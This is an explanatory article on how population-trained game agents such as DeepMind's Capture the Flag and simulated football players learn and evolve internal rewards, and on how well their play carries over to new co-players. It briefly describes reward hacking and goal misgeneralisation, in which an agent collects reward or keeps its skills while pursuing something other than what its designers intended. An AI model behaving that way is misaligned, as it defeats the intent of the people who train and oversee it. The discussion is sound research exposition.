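# Internal rewards and learned representations in population-trained game agents, and how well they carry over to new opponents and partners

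## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to have its own reward and its own model of the game?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that receives information about a game and chooses moves. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, improving by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Some of them learn in a population, where many agents train at the same time and serve as one another's teammates and opponents. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes thirty agents from the AI laboratory DeepMind that learned in this way to play Capture the Flag, a team game in a three-dimensional maze. The paper reports that each agent learned "its own internal reward signal" along with a rich representation of the game.

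The phrases "its own reward" and "its own model of the game" have technical meanings that come mostly from reinforcement learning. These meanings are narrower than the wants and beliefs the phrases suggest when taken loosely.

### Policy, reward, return and value

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its moves. At each step, the policy takes in the information available to the agent (in a video game, usually the picture on the screen plus whatever the agent has stored from earlier) and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. The agent then receives a reward, which is a single number. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards.

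Most algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that lies *k* steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the sum is the discounted return:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Murphy (2024), gives a small example in which the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal. An agent that gets there in 15 steps earns a return of 0.99^15, or 0.86, while one that needs 17 steps earns 0.84. If an agent's policy takes the short route from a certain junction half the time and the long route the other half, the average return from the junction is 0.85, which is the junction's value under this policy. A value function assigns such a number to every situation. The junction itself gives no reward, but its value is high because the agent goes on to reach the goal.

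The agent does not know these values at first and has to estimate them. In the most common method, temporal-difference learning, it moves its estimate for one situation slightly towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. In the junction example, if the current estimate is 0.50, the reward is 0 and the next square's estimate is 0.86, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a target of 0.99 × 0.86 = 0.85. A learning rate of 0.1 then moves the junction's estimate to about 0.535. Repeated updates spread the effect of a reward back to the situations that lead to it.

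A Capture the Flag match takes thousands of actions, so a reward for winning comes long after most of the actions that led to it. If a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, then with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a win a thousand steps away is worth about 0.00004 now. Raising γ to 0.999 increases that to 0.37, but all the actions in a match, good and bad, are still followed by the same result. The agent therefore needs a great many matches to tell good actions from bad ones. The problem is worst for beginners. Jaderberg and colleagues break ties at random, so when neither team manages to capture a flag, the result they learn from is random. In their comparison, an agent trained only on match results learned nothing.

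The usual remedy for such sparse reward is to give the agent set amounts of reward for events that mark progress, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. But someone has to choose the events and the amounts, and a bad choice can lead to what Murphy and others call reward hacking, where the agent collects plenty of reward without doing what the designer intended.

### Finding a reward by search

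In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed using a search to choose the reward an agent learns from. They separate this reward from the standard used to judge the agent, though reinforcement learning usually treats the two as the same. They draw the distinction from evolution. An animal's evolutionary success depends on its offspring, but it learns from hunger, pain and curiosity, which evolved because they tended to lead to offspring. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues apply the same idea to engineering, where the designer uses an objective reward function to evaluate behaviour and separately chooses which reward function to build into the agent.

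A fuller statement followed in 2010, when Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, gave the idea a formal definition. Take an agent *A* with a fixed way of learning, a set R_A of candidate reward functions, a distribution *P* of environments, and a fitness function *F* that scores the whole history *h* of an agent's life. The optimal reward function is

r* = argmax over r in R_A of 𝔼[F(h)],

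where the average runs over environments from *P* and over the histories that result when *A* learns from *r* in them. In practice this means taking each candidate reward in turn, letting fresh agents learn from it in many environments, scoring their lives by *F*, and keeping the reward with the best average. One search nests inside another. The agent searches for a good policy given its reward, and a slower process searches for a good reward given how such agents learn. Since the candidates include the reward that simply pays out whatever *F* counts, the optimal reward can never do worse than that obvious choice.

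An agent can achieve much higher fitness when its reward differs from the fitness measure. In one experiment, a simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird cannot see it from any other square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats. Birds rewarded only for eating averaged 1.09 worms in a lifetime, while birds that moved at random averaged 60.5. The best reward the search found gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently from the same square. Birds with that reward averaged 408.7 worms.

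The novelty bonus helps because the bird's model of its surroundings is limited. The bird learns this model as it goes and uses it to plan, but the model treats what the bird can currently observe as all there is to know. It therefore keeps predicting food where the bird found food before, and a bird rewarded only for food gets stuck. The novelty bonus sends it on to the next corridor. Singh and colleagues conclude more generally that a good reward makes up for the learner's limits. The plain fitness reward would be enough if the learner had a long enough life, a stable world and a learning method sure to reach the best policy. The best reward therefore depends on both the game and the learner, so even before any test there is reason to doubt that it will necessarily suit a different learner.

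This also separates such rewards from shaping rewards in the strict sense, which speed up learning but leave the best policy unchanged, and have less influence as learning goes on. In another of the 2010 experiments, food appeared in closed boxes only during the second half of an agent's life. The best reward penalised agents less for being hungry with a box half open than for being hungry in most other situations. Agents therefore practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps before there was any food, and could already open them when it appeared.

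These worlds are tiny, and the search in the boxes world was nearly brute force, covering 54,000 candidate rewards built from a handful of features. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) later replaced enumeration with a gradient method, which adjusts the reward in the direction that improves the agent's lifetime score. They call the designer's standard the extrinsic reward and the learned one the intrinsic reward. DeepMind calls a learned reward of this sort an "internal reward", and what the slower search selects for can be called the "outer objective".

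### Three meanings of "its own reward"

An agent's "own reward" may mean the signal that trains it, its prediction of that signal, or the goal that its behaviour reveals. A 2009 experiment by Singh and colleagues makes all three easy to see. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains one unit of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry, and none for drinking. But it cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each depending only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty.

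The reward function is the training signal. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst does not count towards fitness. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst, and the range of ideal penalties was narrow, with a peak at 0.04. Rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the agent drinking when it should have eaten.

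The same winning reward gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, which means a fed agent got more reward when it was thirsty. This is probably because the agent is rarely in either condition, so errors in those values had little effect on the search. Interpreting the values in an evolved reward therefore requires first checking how often each one was used.

An agent's value function predicts its future reward. A thirsty, hungry agent receives a reward of −0.05 whether it is next to the water or three squares away, because the reward doesn't depend on location. The nearer square has a higher learned value because the agent can end its thirst sooner from there. Singh and colleagues compare the reward to what psychologists call primary reward, which evolution fixes, and the value function to secondary reward, which an animal acquires by learning what predicts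 primary reward. The reward found by the search reflects the fact that water helps in every environment, while the agent's learned values also reflect which corner the water is in.

The trained agent shuttles between food and water. In the environment where it learned, its goal could be described as eating, avoiding thirst, or walking back and forth between two corners. These goals would lead to different behaviour if someone switched learning off and moved the water. The agent chose its actions from a table indexed by its own position, hunger and thirst, with no entry for the water's location. It follows from this design, without an experiment, that the agent would walk to the old corner and try to drink from an empty square. The learned objective is the goal the policy pursues in cases like this, where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. On this evidence, it would be nearer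 to "go to that corner" than to "avoid thirst", even though the penalty for thirst shaped it. Researchers call the general problem goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Once an agent has stopped learning, it chooses its actions using only its policy, so deleting its reward function would not change how it plays.

### Representation and world model

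A single screen image seldom shows everything that matters. For example, the flag may have left its base ten seconds ago, in a room the agent can no longer see. The standard solution, as Murphy describes it, is for the agent to keep an internal state, which it updates with each new observation and uses to choose its actions. In a recurrent neural network, which feeds its activity at each step into the next, that state is a long list of numbers. A representation is a pattern in those numbers that carries information about the game, such as one that occurs only when a teammate holds the flag.

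In the strict sense, a world model is a component that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, so that the agent can try out moves inside the model before making them. The bird in the worm experiment had a model of this kind, but it was wrong. In the loose sense, a world model is any representation from which one can predict the state of the game or the consequences of an action, whether or not anyone trained the network to predict them. Claims about the Capture the Flag agents use the loose sense, because DeepMind never trained the agents to report facts about the game. The evidence comes largely from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a given fact from the network's activity. Even when a probe can read a fact, the agent's choices may not depend on it.

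### Self-play and populations

In most games, a learning agent needs other players to practise with. In self-play, it practises with copies of itself, which are easy to provide and improve at the same pace as it does. But the agent can cycle through strategies without getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent whose copies all play rock will learn to play paper. Once the copies play paper, it will learn scissors, and then rock again. If it trains against rock players, paper players and scissors players all at once, any single move loses to one of these groups, so the agent has to mix its moves to avoid losing consistently to any of them.

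Jaderberg and colleagues say they trained a population instead because self-play can be unstable and, in its basic form, does not let many agents train at the same time. The same reasoning applies to partners. An agent that has only played with itself as a teammate can rely on habits that no unfamiliar partner shares. Such habits are less useful to an agent whose teammates change during training.

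There is a decent argument for expecting sturdier play from a population, but its strength depends on how varied the population is. Thirty agents with the same network design and the same kind of maps may well settle on the same habits. Population-based training, the method DeepMind used, could make them more alike because it periodically replaces weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. But it can also help find better internal rewards. If each agent has a somewhat different internal reward, match results show which rewards produce winners, and the outer search over rewards can continue while the agents learn.

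### Four kinds of unfamiliar co-player

Whether the play really is sturdy comes out only with co-players (teammates or opponents) that were absent from training. From the least demanding to the most, they are roughly these:

1. **A held-out agent from the same method.** It comes from a separate training run, but it has the same inputs, controls and incentives, and its habits probably lie close to those that the agent has already met.
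2. **An agent from another method.** This may be a scripted bot, whose rules a programmer wrote, or a network that learned by a different algorithm. It may do things that no member of the population ever did.
3. **A human.** People see and react differently from programs, talk to one another, and change their approach in the middle of a match once they notice a pattern.
4. **An opponent that trains against the frozen agent.** Researchers fix the agent's policy and let a second learner play it over and over, so that any weakness becomes the second learner's source of reward.

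This order is inferred from how far each co-player is likely to differ from the training population, and nobody has measured it. Differences in strength can change the order, since a clumsy scripted bot or a person who has never held a gamepad is an easier opponent than a strong held-out agent. For partners, the last entry becomes the easiest rather than the hardest, because a teammate that has trained with the frozen agent has learned to fit in with it.

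An opponent trained against a fixed agent tests the agent's exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain by choosing the best possible reply. Matches with held-out agents, bots and people instead measure average performance against the particular players used. If the trained opponent wins, it has found a real weakness, but if it loses, the agent may be sound or the search may have been too short. Jaderberg and colleagues tested their agent against cut-down versions of itself, scripted bots and human players. They came closest to the hardest test, a trained opponent, when they had two professional game testers practise against a fixed pair of agents.

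All of these tests measure how the policy performs with unfamiliar players. Testing whether the reward transfers would require a different experiment, in which a new agent learns from scratch using the old agent's reward. Zheng and colleagues distinguish between knowledge of "how" to behave, which a policy holds, and knowledge of "what" to strive for, which a reward holds. A policy can transfer poorly even when the reward it was trained on transfers well, and vice versa.

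## How did the Capture the Flag agents get their own rewards?

Each Capture the Flag agent's internal reward was a table of thirteen numbers, one for each kind of event that could happen in a match. DeepMind's researchers chose the events and decided which should add to the agent's reward and which should subtract from it. A slow process then adjusted how much each event counted by copying the numbers of agents that won and randomly changing them.

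### The game

Capture the Flag is a mode of *Quake III Arena*, a first-person shooter from 1999. DeepMind made the game look less violent but kept the rules. Each of two teams has a base with a flag. To score, a player picks up the opposing team's flag by touching it, carries it home and touches their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can also tag opponents with a disc-firing gadget, and tagged players return to their own base after a delay. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag. A player from the team that owns it can then send it home with a touch, or a player from the attacking team can pick it up and carry on. After five minutes, the team with more captures wins.

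A team cannot score while its own flag is missing, so attack depends on defence. If each side is carrying the other's flag, neither can score until somebody tags a carrier.

DeepMind calls its agent FTW, short for "For The Win". FTW agents trained in two-against-two games on maps that changed from match to match. Some were newly generated flat indoor mazes, and others were hilly outdoor landscapes from a stock of about a thousand. Fifteen times a second, or 4,500 times a match, each agent received a small image of its own view and chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Teammates learned separately and could not communicate.

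Jaderberg and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. At fifteen steps a second, this reduces a reward five seconds away to a little under half its full value, and one twenty seconds away to about a twentieth. During the first four and a half minutes of a match, a reward for winning would be reduced to 1% of its full value or less.

### Two optimisations, one inside the other

At each step *t*, the game sends out a signal ρ_t that registers events such as a capture. Jaderberg and colleagues call these signals game points. The agent's internal reward is a function *w* of the signal:

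r_t = w(ρ_t)

Each agent *p* in the population has its own version, w_p, and its own policy, π_p. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the inner objective, which is the discounted sum of internal rewards:

J_inner(π_p | w_p) = 𝔼[ Σ_t γ^t · w_p(ρ_{p,t}) ]

The slower process adjusts w_p to increase the outer objective, which is the chance of winning:

J_outer(w_p, φ_p | Π) = 𝔼[ P(the team of π_p wins) ]

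Here Π is the whole population, and φ_p is the agent's hyperparameters, which are settings of the learning process, such as how far each update moves the network. Both averages are over the maps and co-players that the agent meets in training. Reinforcement learning produces the policy in the outer formula from w_p and φ_p, so the internal reward affects the chance of winning only through what the agent learns from it.

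This is the nested search that Singh and colleagues defined eight years earlier, with winning as the measure of fitness. It differs from theirs in two ways that affect how to interpret the resulting rewards.

An FTW agent's training lasted about 450,000 matches, so training a new agent for every candidate reward, as Singh and colleagues did, would have taken far too much training. DeepMind's method instead changes an agent's reward partway through training and lets the agent keep the skills it already has. The method therefore judges a new reward table by how well it works over the next thousand matches or so for an agent that learned most of its game under earlier tables. A table that suits an expert might be a poor one for a beginner, and the preprint reports no test in which a new agent learned from a finished table.

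The second difference is that an FTW agent's environment keeps changing. It includes 29 other learners, and the best reward for beating them may change as they improve. The bird in the worm experiment faced the same grid however well it did.

The internal reward was one of several training signals. All the agents, including the simpler ones used for comparison, also learned to predict upcoming rewards from recent images and to change parts of the picture. These two side tasks helped train the shared network but did not count towards the internal reward.

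### One round of population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) carries out the outer search. For the thirty FTW agents, a round went as follows.

1. A program drew a map and one agent at random. It then drew three different agents as co-players, favouring those of similar strength, and split the four into two teams at random. Some 1,920 such matches ran in parallel.
2. Every 100 steps, each player's record of images, actions and rewards went to the learning program for that agent, which updated the policy after every 32 records.
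3. The match results updated each agent's Elo rating, a measure of strength borrowed from chess.
4. From time to time, the program compared an agent with another drawn from the population. If the gap was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger agent's policy, internal reward and hyperparameters.
5. The program then altered the inherited numbers at random. Each had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. One hyperparameter, which sets the pace of the slower part of the network, instead got a fresh value between 5 and 19 steps.
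6. The new copy then played 1,000 matches before it could change again, so that its policy had time to adapt to its altered reward.

The matchmaking in step 1 favors opponents of similar skill. An opponent that the first agent would beat 70% of the time is about half as likely to be chosen as an equal, and one that it would beat 90% of the time is about an eighteenth as likely. Agents learn more from close matches because the result is uncertain beforehand.

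Elo ratings turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues took a team's rating *R* to be the sum of its players' ratings, which gives

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_blue − R_red)/400)).

For the comparison in step 4, they estimated how a team of two copies of one agent would do against a team of two copies of the other. These matches never took place in training, where every match had four different agents. The estimate therefore assumes that a team's strength is the sum of its players' strengths, and it would not detect an agent that plays well with others but badly with a copy of itself.

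The preprint's threshold for copying is ambiguous. It says that the losing agent copies the better one if an agent's estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%", but an agent with a 60% chance meets that condition and is already the better of the two. Jaderberg and colleagues probably meant that copying happens when the stronger agent's chance is above 70%, and the weaker agent's is therefore below 30%. By the formula above, that takes a rating gap of about 74 points. If closely matched agents also copied each other, the population would lose its variety much faster.

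If the 5% chance applies to each number separately, as seems intended, the changes to the reward are small. On average, 0.65 of the thirteen weights change each time an agent is copied. In about half of all cases (0.95^13 = 0.51), the copy has the same internal reward as its parent. It takes four 20% increases to roughly double a weight (1.2^4 = 2.07) and three 20% decreases to roughly halve it (0.8^3 = 0.51).

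Step 4 also makes it hard to tell whether an agent wins because of its reward, since agents copy the policy, reward and hyperparameters together. If an already strong agent gets a useless change to its reward, the change spreads along with the agent's skill. The 1,000 matches give a change some time to affect the ratings, but a 20% difference in one of thirteen weights may well be too small to do so.

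### What selection could change and what it could not

The table lists the thirteen events. The second column shows whether the designers made each event a reward or a penalty, and the third gives its default points in *Quake III Arena*. DeepMind used those points as the fixed reward for its comparison agents.

| Event | Sign set by the designers | Default Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
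| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who does not have the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it does not have the flag | − | 0 |
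| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

The default points are zero for seven of the events and never negative, so an agent that learns from them loses no points when the other team scores. The other team's play hurts it only indirectly, for example because it cannot capture a flag while its own team's flag is missing.

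The researchers set the signs of the rewards by hand, and the search could not change them, because multiplying a number by 1.2 or 0.8 never changes its sign or makes it zero. An FTW agent would always get some reward for picking up a flag and some penalty when opponents captured one, and only the sizes of these amounts could evolve. This follows from the method, though the preprint does not discuss it. It rules out the kind of surprise that Singh and colleagues could find, such as the penalty for thirst.

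The table has one value for each event, so an event is worth the same regardless of the score or the time left in the match. Nothing outside the thirteen events earns a reward, including where an agent is or how far it is from something. An agent can still learn to behave differently when it is losing, but only if doing so earns it more reward from these events.

How the weights started out is less clear. Each agent began with its signs multiplied by a random number ε between 0.1 and 10, drawn so that values from 0.1 to 1 were as likely as values from 1 to 10. The formula in the preprint has a single ε, and Jaderberg and colleagues say that they sampled each agent's starting rewards independently. Read literally, this means that an agent's thirteen weights all began at the same size, and the agents differed only in overall scale. But if the program drew a new ε for every event, the thirty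 agents began with very different tables, and in some of them the weight on a pick-up could be up to a hundred times the weight on a capture. Much of the "learning" of rewards could then have been choosing the best of thirty random tables in the first few rounds. The preprint reports that, early in training, agents put a large weight on picking up the flag, which fits separate draws somewhat better.

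*Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, the version published in *Science* in 2019, keeps the claim that each agent learns its own internal reward. In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's post for general readers, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) go further and write that the internal reward lets agents "generate their own internal goals", such as capturing a flag. But the researchers had already listed capturing a flag as a positive event before the first match. They also describe the agents as learning from a single signal per match, whether their team won. This is true of the outer search, which uses only match results, but the inner learning used a stream of thirteen kinds of event that people had already sorted into good and bad.

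"Game points" is also a slightly misleading name for that stream. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the agents' only inputs were pixels and game points, meaning the points a player sees on the scoreboard. But the default points take only five values, and seven events share the value zero, so the training program must have had data on which event occurred to look up thirteen separate weights. The agent's network received some of this information through the reward, but it did not receive the list of events directly.

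The FTW agent's network took the previous step's reward as an input, along with the current image and its last action. A trained agent normally plays the same without its reward function, but the FTW agent could play differently because it would lose a source of information. For instance, a reward could indicate that a teammate out of sight had just picked up a flag, although the screen also shows the status of the flags.

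### How the weights and the behaviour moved

Jaderberg and colleagues plot how three of the thirteen weights changed during training. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled.

This progression seems sensible. A beginner has to find and pick up the other team's flag before it can capture it, so a reward for the pickup is useful early on. Once every agent in the population can do this, winning depends more on stopping the other team, so rewards for tagging and penalties for conceding become more useful. The preprint does not test this explanation, but it fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward depends on what the learner cannot yet do for itself.

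Chance could also have produced changes of this size. With 1,000 matches between changes, 450,000 matches allow about 450 rounds of copying. If an agent copied at every opportunity, each weight would change about 22 times. If selection had no effect and increases were as likely as decreases, a weight would have at least doubled after 22 changes about one time in seven, so about two of the thirteen weights would be expected to double by chance. There were probably far fewer rounds, because agents copied only when they fell behind, and fewer rounds make a doubling by chance much less likely. Still, a doubling in one population is weak evidence that the new value helps. Stronger evidence would be several separate populations whose weights moved the same way, or a comparison with a population in which agents copied one another at random.

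The plotted values are also relative magnitudes, so a weight's share may grow partly because others shrink. Scaling all thirteen weights up or down together does not change which policy is best for the reward, but it does affect learning, because the reward is balanced against other terms in the training objective, including one that encourages varied actions.

To track how the agents' behaviour changed during training, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded matches into two-second pieces and used a program to sort them into 32 groups by what was happening in them. Three groups are especially easy to interpret. Agents learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

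Two of these changes are consistent with the reward weights at the time. Waiting at the opponents' base is a good way to pick up flags, and it appeared while the weight on pick-ups was high. Home defence returned when the penalty for conceding a capture was larger, as Jaderberg and colleagues point out. But the reward may not be the cause, because opponents were also getting better at attacking. Against better attackers, defence helps under almost any reward that favours captures, since a team cannot score while its flag is missing. One could separate the two explanations by holding the penalty at its early value for the rest of training and checking whether home defence still returned, but the preprint reports no such experiment.

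None of the three plotted weights is obviously connected to following a teammate. In DeepMind's post, Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline in following to agents learning to divide the work better.

The agent's network also affected which habits emerged. The full FTW agent has what Jaderberg and colleagues call a temporal hierarchy, with a fast part that updates at every step and a slow part that updates only every several steps. They saw agents wait in the opponents' base only when the network had this hierarchy, even though agents without it also had evolved rewards for the same thirteen events, with the same signs. An agent's reward table is therefore not enough to predict how it will play.

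### How much did the evolved reward add?

DeepMind ran ablations, in which it trained simpler versions of the agent to see what each part of the method contributed. In the table, "hierarchy" means the network with a fast and a slow part.

| Version | Co-players in training | Reward | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Match result only | No |
| Self-play + reward shaping | Copies of itself | Default Quake points | No |
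| PBT + reward shaping | Population of 30 | Default Quake points | No |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | Population of 30 | Evolved internal reward | No |
| FTW | Population of 30 | Evolved internal reward | Yes |

In DeepMind's post, the agent that learned only from match results stayed at a rating of about 500, close to that of an agent that moves at random. The self-play agent trained with the default points did much better but levelled off below strong human players. The full FTW agent passed the average human after about 100,000 matches and strong humans after about 180,000, and finished with a rating of nearly 1600.

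These results show that agents need rewards more often than once per match, but not that those rewards have to evolve. The win-only agent had no internal reward, but it also had no population and none of the automatic hyperparameter tuning that comes with PBT. DeepMind did not report training a population on match results alone, so it is unknown how far a population could make up for such a sparse reward, though the heavy discounting gives little reason to expect that it would help much.

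The best evidence on reward evolution comes from comparing PBT + reward shaping, which trained on the game's default points, with FTW without temporal hierarchy, which trained on evolved rewards. The two had the same population size, network and hyperparameter tuning, and differed only in their reward. In one test, two copies of an agent fetched flags together in a version of the game without opponents. Pairs trained on the default points averaged 14 flags per match, and those trained on evolved rewards averaged 23.

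The difference is large, but only four of the thirteen events can happen in a match without opponents: the agent or its teammate picking up the flag, and either of them capturing it. The fetching result therefore doesn't cover tagging and defence, where two of the three plotted weights changed most.

A more basic problem with crediting the 14-to-23 gap to evolution is that the two versions differ in their starting rewards as well as in whether those rewards could change. From its first match, an FTW agent received some reward or penalty for all thirteen events, including five penalties that the default points lack. The researchers chose which events to reward and which to penalize, and some of the gain could have come from this fuller list without evolution. A control population with the same thirteen signs and frozen starting weights would have separated the two explanations, but the preprint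 does not include one. If that population had matched FTW without temporal hierarchy, the hand-set signs would explain the gain, and if it had stayed near PBT + reward shaping, evolution would. The preprint's comparison shows that the internal reward as a whole beats the default points, but not how much of the benefit came from adjusting the weights.

### A reward fitted to thirty co-players

The outer objective depends on the rest of the population, because an agent's chance of winning depends on whom it plays, and during training each agent played only other members of its population. Matches with scripted bots and people took place in later evaluations and did not affect which rewards survived. Selection therefore favoured reward weights that helped agents beat the 29 others at whatever level they had reached.

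For example, the best penalty for conceding a capture depends on how often opponents threaten to score and how well teammates cover the base. In a population of cautious defenders, agents would seldom concede, so changing the penalty would have little effect on which agents were selected. A large penalty might decide matches in a population of fast attackers. The penalty an agent ends up with therefore reflects the habits of the particular agents it trained with, as well as the rules of the game.

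Ratings within the population also cannot show whether the agents are improving overall. If the agents were cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, some would still be rated above others and the copying would continue. The evaluations against bots and humans are evidence that the FTW agents were getting stronger. But those evaluations measure the policies, and many different reward tables could have produced a good policy.

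Jaderberg and colleagues name three limitations of their method. Population-based training (PBT) searches greedily, and it has difficulty keeping the population diverse. It is also hard to tell which of many actions deserve credit for a later reward, which adds noise to learning. More frequent rewards reduce this noise but do not remove it.

After enough rounds of copying, all thirty agents may descend from a few ancestors, which weakens the claim that each agent has its own reward. A new copy's table usually differs from its parent's in at most one number, so two closely related agents have almost the same internal reward. They also start from the same policy, though their networks then learn from different matches.

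PBT favours rewards that help agents win soon. Singh and colleagues evaluated each agent over its whole lifetime, so their search could find a reward that made agents practise on empty boxes. PBT would probably have discarded such a reward, because an agent that spends thousands of matches on a skill that does not yet win games falls behind in the ratings. Once it has fallen far enough, it copies a stronger agent and loses both the half-learned skill and the reward that encouraged it.

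## What have evolved rewards contained in other games, and do they work for other learners?

In Capture the Flag, the search could only change the sizes of thirteen weights whose signs DeepMind's researchers had already set. Later searches could also change how far ahead each reward counts, whether another player's success adds to or subtracts from an agent's reward, and eventually the reward's program code. Few of these studies directly tested whether the finished reward works for another learner by training a new agent on it.

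### Football with four rewards

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, applied DeepMind's method to simulated football. They trained 32 agents to play two against two. Each agent's body is a sphere with two fixed arms, and it kicks the ball by spinning. A match ends with the first goal or after 45 seconds. The program picks four agents at random for each match, so teammates change, as they did in Capture the Flag.

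Each agent's internal reward has four parts: a reward for scoring, a penalty for conceding, a reward for the player's own speed towards the ball, and a reward for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Goals are rare, but an agent that can't yet score can still earn the speed rewards at almost every step. However, if the reward for running towards the ball were too large, an agent might learn to do nothing else.

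The search adjusts a weight α_j for each part *j*. It also adjusts a separate discount factor γ_j for each part, which the Capture the Flag search did not do. The agent then learns to increase

J = 𝔼[ Σ_j α_j Σ_t γ_j^t · r_{j,t} ].

The agents make 20 decisions a second. With a discount factor of 0.999, a goal half a minute away keeps more than half its value. With a factor of 0.9, a reward only one second away keeps about an eighth. By using different discount factors for different rewards, an agent can therefore value goals across a whole match but value its speed towards the ball only over the next moment.

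During training, the weight on running at the ball fell quickly. The penalty for conceding shrank towards zero early on and grew again towards the end, which Liu and colleagues interpret as agents learning to score first and defend later. The discount factors also diverged, so that scoring, conceding and the ball's speed towards goal counted over a longer time horizon, and running at the ball over a shorter one once the agents had learned to move.

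The Capture the Flag weights also shifted from a beginner's skill, picking up the flag, towards defence. This agreement makes chance a less likely explanation than it was for Capture the Flag alone. But the two populations count as only two trials, however many agents each contained, because agents that copy one another are not independent.

It is also hard to say how much the football agents gained from changing weights. Evolution improved a population that learned from goals alone, and did so soon after copying began at about 2 billion steps. Liu and colleagues then added the speed rewards to a population that was already evolving, but they list no version that has speed rewards with fixed weights. The football study therefore lacks this control, as does the Capture the Flag study. There is better evidence for treating the four parts separately. The version with a value estimate and a discount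 factor for each part reached a given score against outside teams in 15 billion steps instead of 35 billion, although it finished with a lower score than the version without them.

Two years later, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, gave the players humanoid bodies with 56 joints. Training in populations of 16 agents again tuned the weights and discount factors of the rewards for goals and for the two kinds of speed, as well as how closely players kept to skills from earlier drills, such as dribbling and shooting. Players that had the drills but learned from goals alone scored, but they moved slowly and could not get up after a fall.

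In the humanoid study, Liu and colleagues tested whether more rewards would help by adding one for kicking the ball towards a teammate and another for spreading out across the pitch. Players with these rewards did worse overall than players without them, and moved the ball towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. The researchers suspect that the rewards conflicted, and that 16 agents were too few to tune them all, since each extra reward adds a weight and a discount factor. In Capture the Flag, 30 agents may also have been too few to tune 13 weights.

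The humanoid study also split a trained agent's value estimate (the reward it predicted) into its four parts during one recorded play. Most of the estimate came from speed towards the ball, a signal that people had added as a training aid, even though only match results affected which agents survived. The share from scoring rose around a successful shot.

### Measuring whether players respond to one another

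A goal rewards both players on the scoring team, but none of the four standard football rewards is given directly for passing or spreading out, so if players cooperate in these ways, they must learn to do so by trying to score and win. Liu and colleagues developed a measure called counterfactual policy divergence to look for such cooperation. It estimates how much a player's choice of action depends on one object in the scene, such as the ball or a teammate.

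The measurement starts from an ordinary game situation and records the probabilities that the policy gives to its possible actions. It then changes one object's position in the agent's input, leaves everything else alone, and records the new probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, gives the size of the change. The final figure is an average over many situations and many new positions:

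CPD(π, b) = 𝔼[ D_KL( π(· | s with b moved) ‖ π(· | s) ) ].

Suppose a player turns left or right with equal probability, and moving its teammate changes this to 90% left and 10% right. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If moving the teammate made no difference, the divergence would be 0.

In the 2019 study, the ball's position had a stronger effect than any player's. The positions of teammates and opponents began to matter more after about 5 billion steps, around the time when agents ran less directly at the ball and spread out more. A teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's. The shift was larger in the humanoid study. After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed the policy 40 times as much as moving the teammate and 700 times as much as moving an opponent. By the end of training, these ratios had fallen to below 5 and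 about 10.

Memory complicates the measurement because a recurrent network carries information from earlier steps, which may conflict with a teammate's sudden new position. So in 2019, Liu and colleagues measured only agents without memory. For the humanoids, they took the measurement at the first step of a match and gave the memory a random starting state. The humanoid results therefore show only how a player reacts to where the others stand at kick-off, not what it might learn by watching them.

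The measure is stronger evidence than a correlation that the policy depends on the input, because the researchers change the input and observe how the policy changes. But it does not show whether the response is cooperative. A player that always kicked away from its teammate could score as high as one that always passed. Early in training, the humanoids did tend to kick away. In a test scene with a teammate waiting on one wing, they kicked towards that wing less than half the time.

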